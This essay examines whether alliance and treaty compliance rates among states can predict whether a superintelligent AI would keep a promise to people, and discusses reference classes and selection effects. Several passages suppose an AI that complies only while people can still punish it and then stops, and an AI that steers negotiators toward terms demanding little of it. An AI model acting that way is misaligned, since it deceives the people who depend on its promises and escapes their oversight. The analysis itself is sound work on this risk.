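# Interstate treaty compliance rates as evidence on whether a superintelligent AI would keep agreements: the reference-class problem

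## The question and the reference-class problem behind it

A human–AI agreement is a deal in which humans give or allow something now and an AI promises to behave in a certain way, even after it becomes far more capable than they are. Suppose a government lets an AI run its own factories and data centres, copy itself and direct its own research, all of which the government could still forbid. In return, the AI promises to give people a tenth of whatever resources it comes to control, permanently. In the early years, the government can cut off the AI's electricity, and the AI controls little, so a tenth is a small amount. Later it becomes a superintelligent AI, meaning an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that far exceeds humans in nearly every ability that matters for power. Nobody can then force it to hand over the tenth it still owes.

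Before agreeing, the government would want to know how likely the AI is to keep paying in that later period. Good conduct in the early years is weak evidence, because an AI that meant to keep the deal and an AI that meant to drop it would both have reason to pay while the government could switch them off. Each occasion on which a promise falls due is a test, and failing to do what the agreement then requires is a breach. If payment falls due once a year, and the AI has a 99 per cent chance of passing each test independently of the others, the chance that it passes a hundred in a row is about 37 per cent. An agent with settled aims probably would not pass or fail each test independently, so the figure shows only that the pass rate per test can be very different from the chance that a promise holds for good.

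There is no record of whether superintelligent AIs keep their promises, and the closest substitute seems to be the record of states. States are powerful and make formal promises to each other, and no government above them enforces those promises, whereas a firm that breaks a contract can expect to be taken to court. Political scientists have counted how often states keep their treaties, especially their alliance promises in war. These counts give a compliance rate, the share of tests in which the party kept its promise.

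One might use a compliance rate as a prior, the probability one starts from before weighing evidence specific to the case. A prior is informative if it favours some values over others, so a person who spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1 has no informative prior. A weaker claim is that the rate is an upper or lower bound on the probability that the AI would keep the agreement. All of these uses require an inference from what states have done to what one AI would do. Probability theorists have argued about this kind of inference since the nineteenth century.

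### From a frequency to a single case

Philosophers use the term "direct inference" for the step from a known frequency to a probability for a single case. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors rely on it. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, illustrates it with Roland, a male Austrian. If 27.3 per cent of male Austrians smoke, and we know nothing else about Roland, the probability that he smokes is 0.273. If we then learn that he is 32, and that 35.7 per cent of male Austrians of that age smoke, the probability becomes 0.357. The probability depends on what we know about Roland, so it can change while his habits stay the same.

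A reference class is the set of cases whose frequency one uses to estimate a probability, and every individual belongs to many such classes. In the 1860s the English logician John Venn illustrated the problem with a man he called John Smith. If eight in ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, Smith, who is fifty, seems to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching sixty-one. But Smith is also a vertebrate, an Englishman and a tuberculosis sufferer, and each of these classes has its own death rate. Venn thought the difficulty was mild when one class contains another, as mankind contains Englishmen, because the wider class just gives vaguer guidance.

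The problem is harder when the classes only overlap. Venn supposed, with figures he admitted were fanciful, that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten consumptives. Smith, a consumptive Englishman, belongs to both classes. Almost all consumptive Englishmen could die in Madeira, or almost all could recover there, and either outcome would fit both statistics. The reference-class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it isn't obvious which to use. Venn added that a sensible adviser would use the figure for consumptives, since the state of a man's lungs has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. He also saw that this advice relies on knowledge about causes that neither statistic contains. Anyone who picks a class for an AI will rely on such knowledge too, and it is better to do so openly.

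Venn's insurance office has another weakness that matters for treaties. Its tables stay accurate only while customers of each kind keep arriving in the same proportions. Once consumptive Englishmen notice that they pay less by registering as consumptives, they all do so, and both sets of figures become inaccurate. A selection effect is a distortion in a measured rate that arises because the cases counted are not typical of all cases. Treaty counts can be distorted in this way from the start, because governments choose which promises to make.

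The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, and most later writers start from this rule. Thorn restates it as two principles in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*. The notation freq(T | R) means the share of class R that has property T.

- If a person has good reason to believe that freq(T | R) = u, and that the individual c belongs to R, then that person has a reason, which further information can overturn, to believe that c has T with probability u.
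- Further information does overturn it if c also belongs to some narrower class R′ inside R, and freq(T | R′) differs from u.

Roland's age matters because of the second principle. The rule uses the narrowest class with reliable statistics because even narrower classes have too few members. Venn had said much the same, that one keeps widening the class until the gain in numbers no longer makes up for the loss in similarity. The narrowest possible class contains only John Smith. Its frequency of survival is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until he dies.

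The philosopher Alan Hájek raises two objections to the rule. It assumes that there is a narrowest class, but in practice several classes may be equally narrow, or two may overlap without either being narrower, as with Englishmen and consumptives. It also uses the vague word "reliable" without specifying how many cases are enough or how old they may be. Reliability comes in degrees, so two careful people can both follow the rule, stop at different classes, and reach different probabilities. This is a practical problem for treaties, because every restriction that makes past cases more like a human–AI agreement (only very unequal partners, say, or only promises without a time limit) also leaves fewer of them to count.

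Reichenbach's answer for overlapping classes was to form no judgement until somebody collects figures for the overlap. Thorn grants that this protects people from unjustified beliefs but thinks it gives up too much. Suppose that 60 per cent of small-breed dogs live to twelve, that 40 per cent of boarhounds do, and that a neighbour's dachshund, Flint, is both a small breed and a boarhound. Without further information, Thorn finds it reasonable to put Flint's chances somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A later paper, *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019), argues more generally that overlapping classes often still allow an informative conclusion. That may be right as advice about belief, but it guarantees nothing about the dogs, because small boarhounds as a group could live to twelve far more often than either figure suggests, just as Venn's consumptive Englishmen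 could nearly all die or nearly all recover. Two measured rates therefore do not by themselves set an upper or lower bound for a case that shares features with both classes. Setting one requires an argument about why the case should fall on one side.

Thorn also describes a trick that any rule that favors narrower reference classes has to block. Take the class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. Flint belongs to it, it is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members live to twelve. Nobody should conclude from this that Flint will die young. One could similarly build a class from a particular AI and all the conquerors who broke their word. The flaw in that class is obvious, but it is easy to make a milder version of the same mistake by picking historical examples with the answer already in mind.

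Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what an event's probability is, if it changes with the class in which one places the event. He thinks this problem dissolves once one gives up the idea that an event has a probability on its own, because he takes probability to be fundamentally the probability of one proposition given another. Smith's chance of surviving Madeira given that he is English and his chance given that he is consumptive are different quantities, and they contradict each other no more than the distances from Paris to Rome and from Paris to Oslo do. The epistemological problem is which of these quantities should guide belief and action, and Hájek concedes that it remains. Smith has to decide whether to board the ship, and he cannot learn from a list of correct conditional probabilities which one to act on. The government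 in the opening example has the same problem.

Hájek argues that the reference-class problem, usually treated as a defect of frequentism (the view that probabilities are frequencies), also arises in different forms for versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations. In his view, the versions that avoid it have so little content that it is unclear why anyone should let probability guide them. For example, someone who reports a 70 per cent credence that the AI will pay, but regards any coherent number as equally rational, has avoided choosing a class but has given the government no reason to rely on the 70. Thorn objects that arguments from the reference-class problem rarely do more than describe it. Thorn is also less pessimistic about direct inference, and argues that Hájek's scepticism about it rests on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. These objections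 have some force where good statistics exist for classes to which the individual clearly belongs.

### No AI belongs to the class of states

John Smith is both an Englishman and a consumptive, so the dispute is over which true description to use. The first of Thorn's principles requires that the individual belong to the class. A superintelligent AI does not belong to the class of states, so a frequency among states supports no direct inference about it, strong or weak. In the usual reference-class problem, there are too many classes with known frequencies to choose from, but here no class with a known frequency clearly contains the human–AI agreement.

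Widening the reference class from states to all agents that make agreements would include a superintelligent AI. Direct inference would then require knowing how often such agents keep their promises, which nobody has measured. Political scientists have measured it for states, but applying their rate to the whole class requires assuming that states are typical in how they treat a promise that no one can force them to keep. Whether they are typical in this way is most of what the government wanted to find out.

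A formal rule would still let us estimate the rate for superintelligent AIs, but the rule is flawed. Wallmann examines this rule, which comes from Kyburg and Teng, two theorists of direct inference. It covers cases where the figures for a narrow class are less precise than those for a broad one. Under this rule, we use the broad class's figures if the range of possible values for the narrow class contains the whole range for the broad class. Suppose we accept a rate of 0.8 for all agents that make agreements. We know only that the rate for superintelligent AIs lies between 0 and 1. That range contains 0.8, so we would use 0.8 for superintelligent AIs despite knowing nothing about their actual rate.

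Wallmann retells an example of how this goes wrong. An urn company orders balls of which 51 per cent are red, but its Taiwan division orders an unknown share of red balls, somewhere between 1 and 52 per cent. A guest wins a meal for guessing the colour of a ball from an urn labelled as made in Taiwan. Under the rule, red has a probability of 0.51, so the guest should guess red. Yet nearly all the possible values for the Taiwan division are below one half, so black is plainly the better guess. Imprecise knowledge about the narrow class can still favour one answer, and when it does, a precise figure for the broad class misleads. Whether people's knowledge about superintelligent AIs favours one answer, and which one, depends on arguments about motives and power that treaty counts don't include.

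The other repair is to drop the claim of common membership and argue by analogy. States resemble the AI in some respects, so what is true of states may be true of the AI. This argument depends on whether those similarities are what make states keep their word. If states comply because breach brings trouble later, the analogy holds only if the AI would face comparable trouble. Any such comparison will have to consider enforcement, meaning the penalties that the wronged party or others can impose after a breach, and the capability gap, meaning the difference between the parties in power to get their way by force, skill or planning. Small states have often signed treaties with large ones, so states offer some evidence about gaps. But the large states were still made up of human beings and had other large states to reckon with.

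### Reference-class forecasting and its critics

Forecasters face the same choice between class and analogy, but use different terms for it. Reference-class forecasting estimates the probability of an event from how often similar events happened in similar situations, setting aside the details of the case at hand. This is often called taking the outside view, while reasoning from those details is called taking the inside view. Reference-class forecasting has a good reputation partly because the best performers in the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied used it heavily.

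In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), a forecaster of AI progress, argues that the outside view's good reputation has spread to methods that have not earned it. He had earlier urged people to use the outside view more, but then noticed them applying the term to extending trend lines, deferring to experts, averaging several methods by intuition, adjusting for a suspected bias by an arbitrary amount, and dismissing claims because they sounded weird. By his rough estimate, only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The post opens with someone who says that because no one has seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid climb by AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it), any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo replies that the reverse is true, since the outside view would be most useful if many takeoffs had already happened. Similarly, the lack of any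 past agreements with superintelligent AIs is a poor reason to trust compliance rates from other cases, such as treaties between states.

Kokotajlo would let people keep using reference classes and analogies, but he wants them to say which they are using. He describes an analogy as like a reference class but held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a test. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the argument is an analogy, whatever its author calls it. By this test, the step from states to a superintelligent AI is clearly an analogy. Luxembourg and the Soviet Union were very different states, but people ran both, and neither could copy its government overnight or outthink all the other states combined. Yudkowsky also predicted that banning the phrase "outside view"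 would do little good, because people would still choose the class that gave the answer they wanted and would now call it reference-class forecasting.

Defenders of looser methods can fairly reply that the forecasters in Tetlock's studies did well, even though any political event belongs to a great many reference classes and no formula picks among them. People who reason from a detailed causal story about society do poorly on average, so a rough class does not have to be very good to beat that alternative. One defender recalled an argument that human-level AI would follow human-level hardware, because AI systems had just reached the intelligence of insects at about the time computers reached insects' computing power. Researchers had been announcing insect-level machines for decades, and those earlier announcements, though a rough reference class, were a good reason to doubt the latest one.

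Yudkowsky's view is that the successes came from predicting new cases of the same kind as the old ones, as when someone predicts how late the Christmas presents will be this year from how late they were in other years, or extends a twenty-year linear trend by another five years. A commenter objected that treating next year as the same kind of case as past years is also a judgement, only an easier one, so the difference is one of degree. That seems right, but the difference is very large here. Tournament questions resolve within a few years, so forecasters find out whether they chose a useful reference class. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligent AIs. The reply's comparison still holds, because the alternative to a treaty count is a theory about the motives of a mind that no one has met, and such theories have no track record either. Treaty counts can therefore still serve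 as one rough input, but the comparison doesn't establish how much weight they deserve.

A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought a permanent ban on the term "outside view" was too absolute, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and both remain useful. The reviewer suggested asking speakers which outside view they mean. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by the ban. Both would probably want anyone who applies a treaty compliance rate to an AI to say how the AI is supposed to resemble the states whose compliance was measured.

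### Many predictions and a single one

One might hope that better statistics would settle the choice of class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show that this hope is sound for some problems and empty for others. They illustrate the hard sort with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, and nine of the ten paid. Three were Canadians, and two of the three paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout, the only one there. The probability that he sneaked in is 0.99 if one goes by the whole crowd, 0.1 by the scouts and about 0.33 by the Canadians. (The numbers do happen to give him away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers where there were only ten, so somebody counts twice, and only Alfred can. He paid. A little reasoning about how the facts fit together did what choosing among the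 three classes could not.)

A hospital might use two models to predict which of its thousands of patients will soon be readmitted. Both models may match the observed averages in every group anyone has checked and still give many patients very different probabilities. Roth and Tolbert show that this disagreement need not last. Suppose the two predictions differ by more than some small amount ε for at least a share ε of patients. Those patients fall into two groups, those to whom the first model gives the higher probability and those to whom the second does. At least one of these groups contains ε/2 or more of all patients. Within that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so the true rate must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them. The hospital can look up what happened to the patients in that group, find out which model is wrong, and correct it.

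The disagreement between the two models is the most useful thing about them, because it shows where to look for errors. Each correction lowers a model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end, and it ends with two models that nearly agree on almost all patients. If both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and the hospital wants them to agree to within 0.05 on 95 per cent of patients, with 95 per cent confidence, Roth and Tolbert's formulas give around 800 rounds of correction and some 34,000 data points, which a large hospital system can manage.

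The method gives no information about a single case, as Roth and Tolbert stress, and it cannot help the government with its AI. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of lasting payment at 0.8 and another at 0.1. To reconcile them, somebody would have to count breaches in new cases from the population they disagree about, which is superintelligent AIs that have made promises to people. There are no such cases. Data on more treaties would make the estimate for states more precise, but the advisers may already agree about states, and the data would not settle their disagreement about AIs. The government could make many small bargains with weaker AIs and count the breaches, which would at least be evidence about AIs, but those AIs would all have kept or broken their word while people could still punish them.

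People disagree about whether a single case deserves special treatment. Wallmann takes from another of Thorn's papers an argument for matching one's probability to the frequency in a class. Suppose someone gives the same probability v to every member of a class and is scored by the average squared distance between v and the truth, counting 1 for members that have the property and 0 for the rest. The score is best when v equals the frequency of the property in the class. This is a good reason for an insurer to match the frequency, since an insurer makes a prediction for every member. Someone who will predict only once would be following a policy meant for a long series of cases they will never face.

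The philosopher John Pollock, whom Wallmann quotes, was not troubled by this worry, because "all cases are single cases" and a person who reasons well in each of them will tend to be right. That works when someone makes many separate decisions and later successes can make up for one mistake. It is less comforting if a mistake about one agreement leaves nobody able to make another. Jon Williamson, another philosopher Wallmann discusses, prefers a cautious rule that minimizes the worst expected loss. Where the best estimate is 0.25 and the statistics support anything from 0.1 to 0.4, his rule gives 0.4, the value closest to an even chance. For an invented treaty compliance rate of 0.8, with a range from 0.7 to 0.9, it would give 0.7. Even this caution covers only the risk of having counted too few treaties, because the range reflects how well the sample represents states, and the AI is not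 a state.

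## What interstate compliance rates count

The rate of 0.8 in the last example was only an illustration, and there is no agreed figure. Published estimates of how often states keep their alliance promises in war range from about 14 to about 75 per cent. Some of that spread reflects real differences between periods, but much of it comes from how researchers define a promise, a test of that promise, and help to an ally.

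Alliances are studied the most because wars make it easy to find cases that test them. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues define an alliance as a written agreement in which at least two independent states promise to give aid in a military conflict, remain neutral, refrain from aggression or, at the weakest, consult in a crisis. A state can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but it may lose an army keeping a promise of defence. Most of these studies count each alliance in each war separately, so a war that triggers four alliances produces four tests.

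### From 27 per cent to 75 per cent

The first statistical studies, published in 1980, asked whether a state's allies joined it when it went to war. Alan Ned Sabrosky covered 1816 to 1965, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King covered almost the same period. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, says that allies joined in 27 per cent of cases in Sabrosky's study and 23 per cent in Siverson and King's. According to the ASPI Strategist's *Do alliances work?* (2012), Sabrosky found that allies stayed out of the war in 61 per cent of cases and fought on the other side in 12 per cent. His measure ignored what the allies had promised, so it doesn't show whether those that stayed out broke their word.

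Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell tried to correct this in 2000. They started from a list of wars and identified the belligerents that had allies. They then read the treaties to see whether each war triggered the alliance promise (the triggering event is called the *casus foederis*), and only then checked whether the ally had kept it. Under their rule, an ally honoured its commitment if it stayed neutral as promised, or if it fought alongside its partner after promising either to do so or only to stay neutral. It violated the commitment if it fought against its partner or failed to provide the help it had promised.

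The American obligation under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a Cold War defence pact, covered only communist aggression. Pakistan was a member when it went to war with India in 1971, but the treaty did not oblige the United States to help. American absence would count as a failure under Sabrosky's question, but under Leeds, Long and Mitchell's approach the war was not a test of the treaty, because it did not trigger the obligation.

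With these rules, the share of promises kept rose to 74.5 per cent for 1816 to 1944. This period is two decades shorter than Sabrosky's, so the new definitions may not explain the whole rise. The definitions also count promises that a state can keep without effort. A government that wants an AI to hand over a tenth of its resources every year is asking for something closer to a defence promise than to a promise of neutrality, and a rate that combines the two may overstate how often states keep defence promises.

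*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) used detailed data on commitments from the same years and found that states fulfilled them about 75 per cent of the time. The two figures support each other less than independent findings would, because the same scholar led both studies and they cover the same wars.

### The low figures after 1945

The political scientists Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later applied the same method to the years 1816 to 2003. According to Storm, they found that states honoured 50 per cent of their alliance commitments in that period and 41.18 per cent of their defence pacts, but only 13.95 per cent of defence pacts after 1945.

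These percentages rest on small counts. Storm gives 59 tests before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on, 102 in all. The rate of 41.18 per cent is 42 successes in 102 tests, and 13.95 per cent is 6 in 43, which leaves 36 successes in the 59 earlier tests, or 61 per cent. So even before 1945, the success rate for defence pacts in this data set seems to have been lower than the well-known figure of three in four.

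The six successes are also less certain than two decimal places suggest. Storm's table of cases from 1945 on has 44 rows, six of them successes. One of the six is the wartime agreement between the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, which contained only a promise to join an attack. Without it, the count for defence pacts is 5 in 43, or 11.6 per cent. However, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann treat the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because of how their list of war participants recorded New Zealand. A newer version of the list has New Zealand taking part, which makes the pact a success and brings the count back to six. The published 13.95 per cent may therefore be right, but with a different set of six successes.

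The Korean case also shows that the rate counts alliances rather than individual allies. Australia and the United States both fought in Korea, yet the whole alliance counted as a failure because New Zealand was supposedly absent. If each of ten allies independently has a 95 per cent chance of sending help, all ten will send it only about 60 per cent of the time, so a large alliance can have a poor record even when nearly every member is dependable. The worry in a human–AI agreement is about one party's conduct, so a rate per ally would be a closer match than a rate per alliance.

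The 44 cases are also not independent of one another. They come from 20 conflicts, and ten of the cases come from two wars, the Sinai war of 1956 and the Six Day War of 1967. The Arab League's collective promise appears seven times, each time as a failure.

Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, use updated data and find higher reliability. They give several estimates, some per alliance and some per ally, and estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly among multilateral alliances, and trace the low multilateral figure to a small number of closely related cases. Such cases cannot fully explain the low rate in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's older data, where removing all 14 rows that Storm's table labels multilateral raises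 the rate only to 6 in 30, or 20 per cent.

The table compares these estimates. It includes an unpublished paper by Leeds and Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay, which Storm could not find and knows through a citation by other scholars.

| Study | Period | What counts as keeping the promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | The ally fought on the same side, whatever the treaty required | 27% |
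| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | The same | 23% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | The ally did what the treaty required in a war that triggered it | 74.5% |
| Leeds | 1816–1944 | The state fulfilled its specific commitment in war | About 75% |
| Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay | 1816–1991 | The ally intervened alongside its partner | 52% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all commitments | 1816–2003 | As for Leeds, Long and Mitchell, with a fixed threshold for taking part in a war | 50% |
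| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | The same | 41.18% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts after 1945 | 1945–2003 | The same | 13.95% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | The allies fulfilled an alliance that war invoked, under several coding rules | About two-thirds |

Someone can cite real research on alliances to support the prior they want on whether the AI would keep agreements, whether that is high (the third row) or low (the eighth).

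### How much help is enough

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used an existing data set of wars to decide whether an ally had helped. In that data set, a state takes part in a war if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. The war must be between states and cause at least 500 battle-related deaths within twelve months. These clear thresholds let other researchers repeat the count, but they reduce help of any size to a yes or a no, so an ally that sends 900 soldiers and loses 50 of them counts as not having helped.

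Storm examines one such case at length, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. On 23 August, mainland Chinese artillery began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwan-held islands near the mainland coast. The United States and Taiwan had a defence treaty in which each declared that it would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The Americans sent howitzers and air-to-air missiles, and the missiles helped Taiwan's pilots win their battles. American forces escorted supply boats and landed guns on Kinmen that could fire nuclear shells, and an American official announced that US forces were ready to use nuclear weapons. On 6 October the mainland government declared a ceasefire, on condition that the escorts stop.

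Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count American support for Taiwan short of war as a violation of the defence treaty. Storm objects that such support can serve a defence treaty's purpose, and can even make fighting unnecessary. The objection has some force. The treaty required only that the parties "act", although Storm also finds that the United States had a reputational, moral and possibly legal obligation to use force. The United States therefore kept its promise on a literal reading of the text, but not if the test is whether it went to war for Taiwan.

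Some promises conflict with each other. When El Salvador and Honduras fought in 1969, the United States had committed to defend both under two treaties that covered the Americas, so it could not fight for one without fighting the other. The data set records two American violations. The United States had defence commitments to 71 states through 19 alliances, but Storm finds only five tests of them between 1945 and 2003, and no successes. None of the five involved NATO, whose members have invoked their mutual defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That does not count as a test under these rules because the attacker was not a state.

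A human–AI agreement could avoid some of this vagueness, since "a tenth of all resources" is more definite than "act to meet the common danger". It would still need a rule for partial performance. If the AI owes 10 per cent, a yes-or-no count records a breach whether it hands over 9 per cent or nothing, though the people who depend on those resources would consider these outcomes very different. Storm recommends measuring degrees of reliability for alliances, and a forecast about the AI would need to do the same to make clear what its probability refers to.

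### Promises that ask for little

Outside alliances, scholars mostly describe compliance in words rather than percentages. In a 1998 review, the political scientist Beth Simmons noted that even some leading realists, who doubt that law restrains states much, would admit that compliance with international law is fairly widespread. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that no empirical procedure can establish the general level of compliance with international agreements. They see "states generally comply" and "states break agreements whenever it suits them" as rival starting assumptions rather than testable hypotheses.

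One reason for their doubt is that a treaty that binds a state all the time may have no natural unit for counting compliance. Suppose a state promises not to test a weapon, keeps the promise for ten years and then tests one. The state complied more than 99.9 per cent of the time if each day counts as an occasion for compliance, but it failed if the treaty is the unit. Alliance researchers can treat wars as the tests, but arms control, trade and human rights treaties often have no similar events to count. An AI's promise never to interfere with human government would have the same problem, while a promise to pay once a year would have set dates on which to count compliance.

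Chayes and Chayes also argue, against the usual explanation of breach, that states often depart from a treaty without having calculated that breach would benefit them. The wording may be ambiguous, the state may lack the capacity to do what it promised, or social and economic conditions may have changed unexpectedly. They would therefore judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is acceptable given what the treaty is meant to protect, rather than by whether every party complies strictly.

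This account does not fit every treaty. Some countries missed their targets under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution, although its language is clear, its parties have not disagreed about what it requires, and they had adequate time to meet their obligations. Countries with greater political capacity did not comply better, so ambiguity and incapacity seem to explain little of the noncompliance.

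If the account were generally right, high compliance rates would be good news about states' intentions, because much of the remaining failure would be inadvertent. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that this conclusion is premature. They largely accept that states comply well with regulatory treaties, and have done so with little attention to enforcement. But they object that states write the treaties they later obey, and often write ones that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a high compliance rate can mean that the treaties were easy to keep.

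A made-up example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose that 80 of 100 treaties require nothing new and states keep 95 per cent of them, while the other 20 require substantial sacrifice and states keep 40 per cent. The overall compliance rate is 84 per cent. Anyone who used that figure to predict compliance with a treaty requiring substantial sacrifice would overestimate the chance by more than a factor of two. Real treaties may not divide in this way, but the overall rate alone cannot show whether they do.

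Which group a human–AI agreement resembles depends on what the AI wants. If it would leave people a tenth of its resources without any deal, promising to do so requires no sacrifice, and good compliance would be unsurprising. If it has other uses for those resources, the deal resembles one of the twenty burdensome treaties. The government cannot tell which is true when it signs, whereas a state's negotiators have at least some idea of what the other side would do without a treaty.

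A similar effect applies to alliances. Governments tend to ally with states whose survival already matters to them, and forming an alliance is itself burdensome. Theorists who model alliances mathematically have concluded from this burden that leaders who form an alliance will probably honour it. Some of their models predict no violations, or almost none. These theorists therefore have to explain why states broke even a quarter of their promises before 1945. The answer may lie in which alliances get tested, or in what happens between signature and war.

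### Wars that find the doubtful alliances

A state considering an attack may leave its target alone if it expects the target's allies to fight. The most credible alliances would then prevent the wars that would have tested them, and the alliances that do face war would be less reliable than average. This effect lowers the measured compliance rate, whereas treaties that are easy to keep raise it.

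Storm provides some evidence on how few alliances are tested. Under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's method, 53 per cent of the 104 defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944 were tested, compared with 19 per cent of the 178 active between 1945 and 2003. Successful deterrence could explain this fall, particularly since nuclear weapons now protect some of the strongest states and their allies. But wars between states have also become less common for other reasons, and the method leaves out conflicts with non-state armed groups. The sample after 1945 therefore covers a small share of all alliances, but these figures don't show how different the rest are.

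Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm and would hold 90 per cent of the time, while 20 are doubtful and would hold 30 per cent of the time. The average for all alliances is 78 per cent. If attackers challenge 5 per cent of the firm alliances and half of the doubtful ones, they challenge four firm alliances and ten doubtful ones, and the average for those fourteen is about 47 per cent. The attackers' choice of targets lowers the measured rate by 31 points, even though no alliance has become less reliable.

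A challenge need not become a war, so the real process has at least one more step. In *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, Johnson and Wolford (2023) find that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets in disputes, as the selection argument predicts, but that their disputes are the least likely to escalate, plausibly because a state that expects no help gives way before fighting starts. In the example above, suppose that half the disputes involving firm alliances become wars, but only a fifth of those involving doubtful ones. There would then be two wars of each kind, and the measured rate would be 60 per cent. The second step undoes part of the distortion from the first, but the final rate alone doesn't show how much remains.

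The political scientists Mark Nieman and Doug Gibler put more weight on location. They find that alliances in hostile surroundings face more tests and that allies there break more promises, while alliances in peaceful regions rarely face a test. A low compliance rate may therefore reflect how dangerous the promises were to keep, even if the governments were just as sincere when they made them. This affects any comparison with an AI, because a war tests willingness to accept heavy losses under pressure, while a superintelligent AI might find a yearly payment trivial.

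There is no reason to expect the effects of easy promises and hard tests to cancel out and leave the measured rate about right. The first effect concerns how much a treaty demands and the second concerns which treaties face war, and no one has measured either well enough to subtract one from the other. The second may not arise in the government's case, because the AI's payment would fall due every year whether or not anybody doubted it, so no attacker would be choosing when the promise was tested. The first effect would remain, and it might be stronger, since an AI that was good at bargaining could steer the negotiators towards terms that demanded little of it.

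### What changes between signature and test

Leeds offers the other answer to the theorists' puzzle. If leaders form only alliances they expect to honour, violations should occur mainly where something has changed since they signed, or where breaking a promise harms the state little. The evidence from 1816 to 1944 fits this. Changes in states' power since the alliance began strongly predict violation, as do changes in how states make policy. Major powers and non-democratic states also broke their commitments more often, and Leeds argues that both suffer less for doing so.

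Johnson and Wolford, drawing on Leeds's results, note that both increases and decreases in military capability are associated with violations. A state may no longer need its partner after growing much stronger, or may be unable to help after growing much weaker. These changes are usually limited among states, since a country that doubles its army still has rivals and borders. In a human–AI agreement, both sides expect a much larger change from the start. Judged by this predictor alone, a human–AI agreement would belong with the alliances that states broke more often than average.

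The finding about policymaking also has a rough parallel if developers retrain the AI or replace it with a successor after it has made a promise. But Leeds studied new governments and constitutions, and alliance data cannot show whether a retrained AI is still the party that made the promise.

Nieman and Gibler dispute one of Leeds's predictors, democracy. They argue that democracies look more reliable only because most of them live in peaceful regions, where war rarely tests their promises. After accounting for these surroundings, they find that democracies are as reliable as other states. Shared democratic institutions, they note, did not stop France from abandoning Czechoslovakia in 1938. A similar doubt could apply to changes in power, since rapid shifts may be more common in dangerous times and the danger could explain some of the violations. That possibility weakens the claim that shifts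 in power cause violations, but a forecaster could still use the correlation.

Following Reichenbach's rule, the government might count only promises of costly action by major powers, in alliances where one party had become much stronger since signing. That would leave only a few of the 59 defence tests before 1945.

### From one test to a lasting promise

The percentages so far each describe a single test. If the AI passes each test with probability 0.75, independently of the others, its chance of passing ten in a row is about 6 per cent.

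The assumption of independence does most of the damage here. Suppose instead that parties come in two equally common kinds. One kind always complies, and the other complies half the time. On a first test the overall rate is again 75 per cent, since half the parties comply for certain and half of the remainder comply by chance. The probability of passing ten tests is now

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.5005,

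or about 50 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the parties that always comply, because a party of the other kind has less than one chance in a thousand of getting through. A researcher who saw only first tests would report the same 75 per cent in both worlds, although the promise is more than eight times as likely to last in the second.

In a third pattern, which is worse for the government, every party faces twenty tests, passes the first fifteen and fails the last five. The pooled pass rate is again 75 per cent, but the chance of passing the first ten tests is 100 per cent and the chance of passing all twenty is zero. An AI would behave this way if it paid while people could punish it and stopped as soon as they could not.

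Long sequences of tests for the same parties could distinguish these patterns. In the first world, a party that has passed one test has a 75 per cent chance of passing the next. In the second, passing the first test raises the chance of passing the next to about 83 per cent, because it is evidence that the party is the kind that always complies. In the third, the chance is 100 per cent until the sixteenth test, when it falls to zero, so even a long clean record would not help predict the failure.

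Alliance data contain few such sequences. Storm's figures imply that the 43 tests from 1945 on involved roughly 34 alliances, so most alliances were tested only once. The Arab League's seven failures don't establish that it was a persistently unreliable kind of party, because if every test in that period had the same 86 per cent chance of failure, seven failures in a row would happen about one time in three. The record is compatible both with a fixed failure rate for all alliances and with large differences between them, and these possibilities have very different consequences for a promise that has to last.

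The League's record also differs from the government's situation in that the League's treaty outlasted its members' failures to honor it. They failed in 1956 and again in 1967, and the treaty was still in force when the Iraq War began in 2003. States often survive a broken promise and keep the alliance. After a superintelligent AI's first breach, people might have no agreement left and no way to get another.

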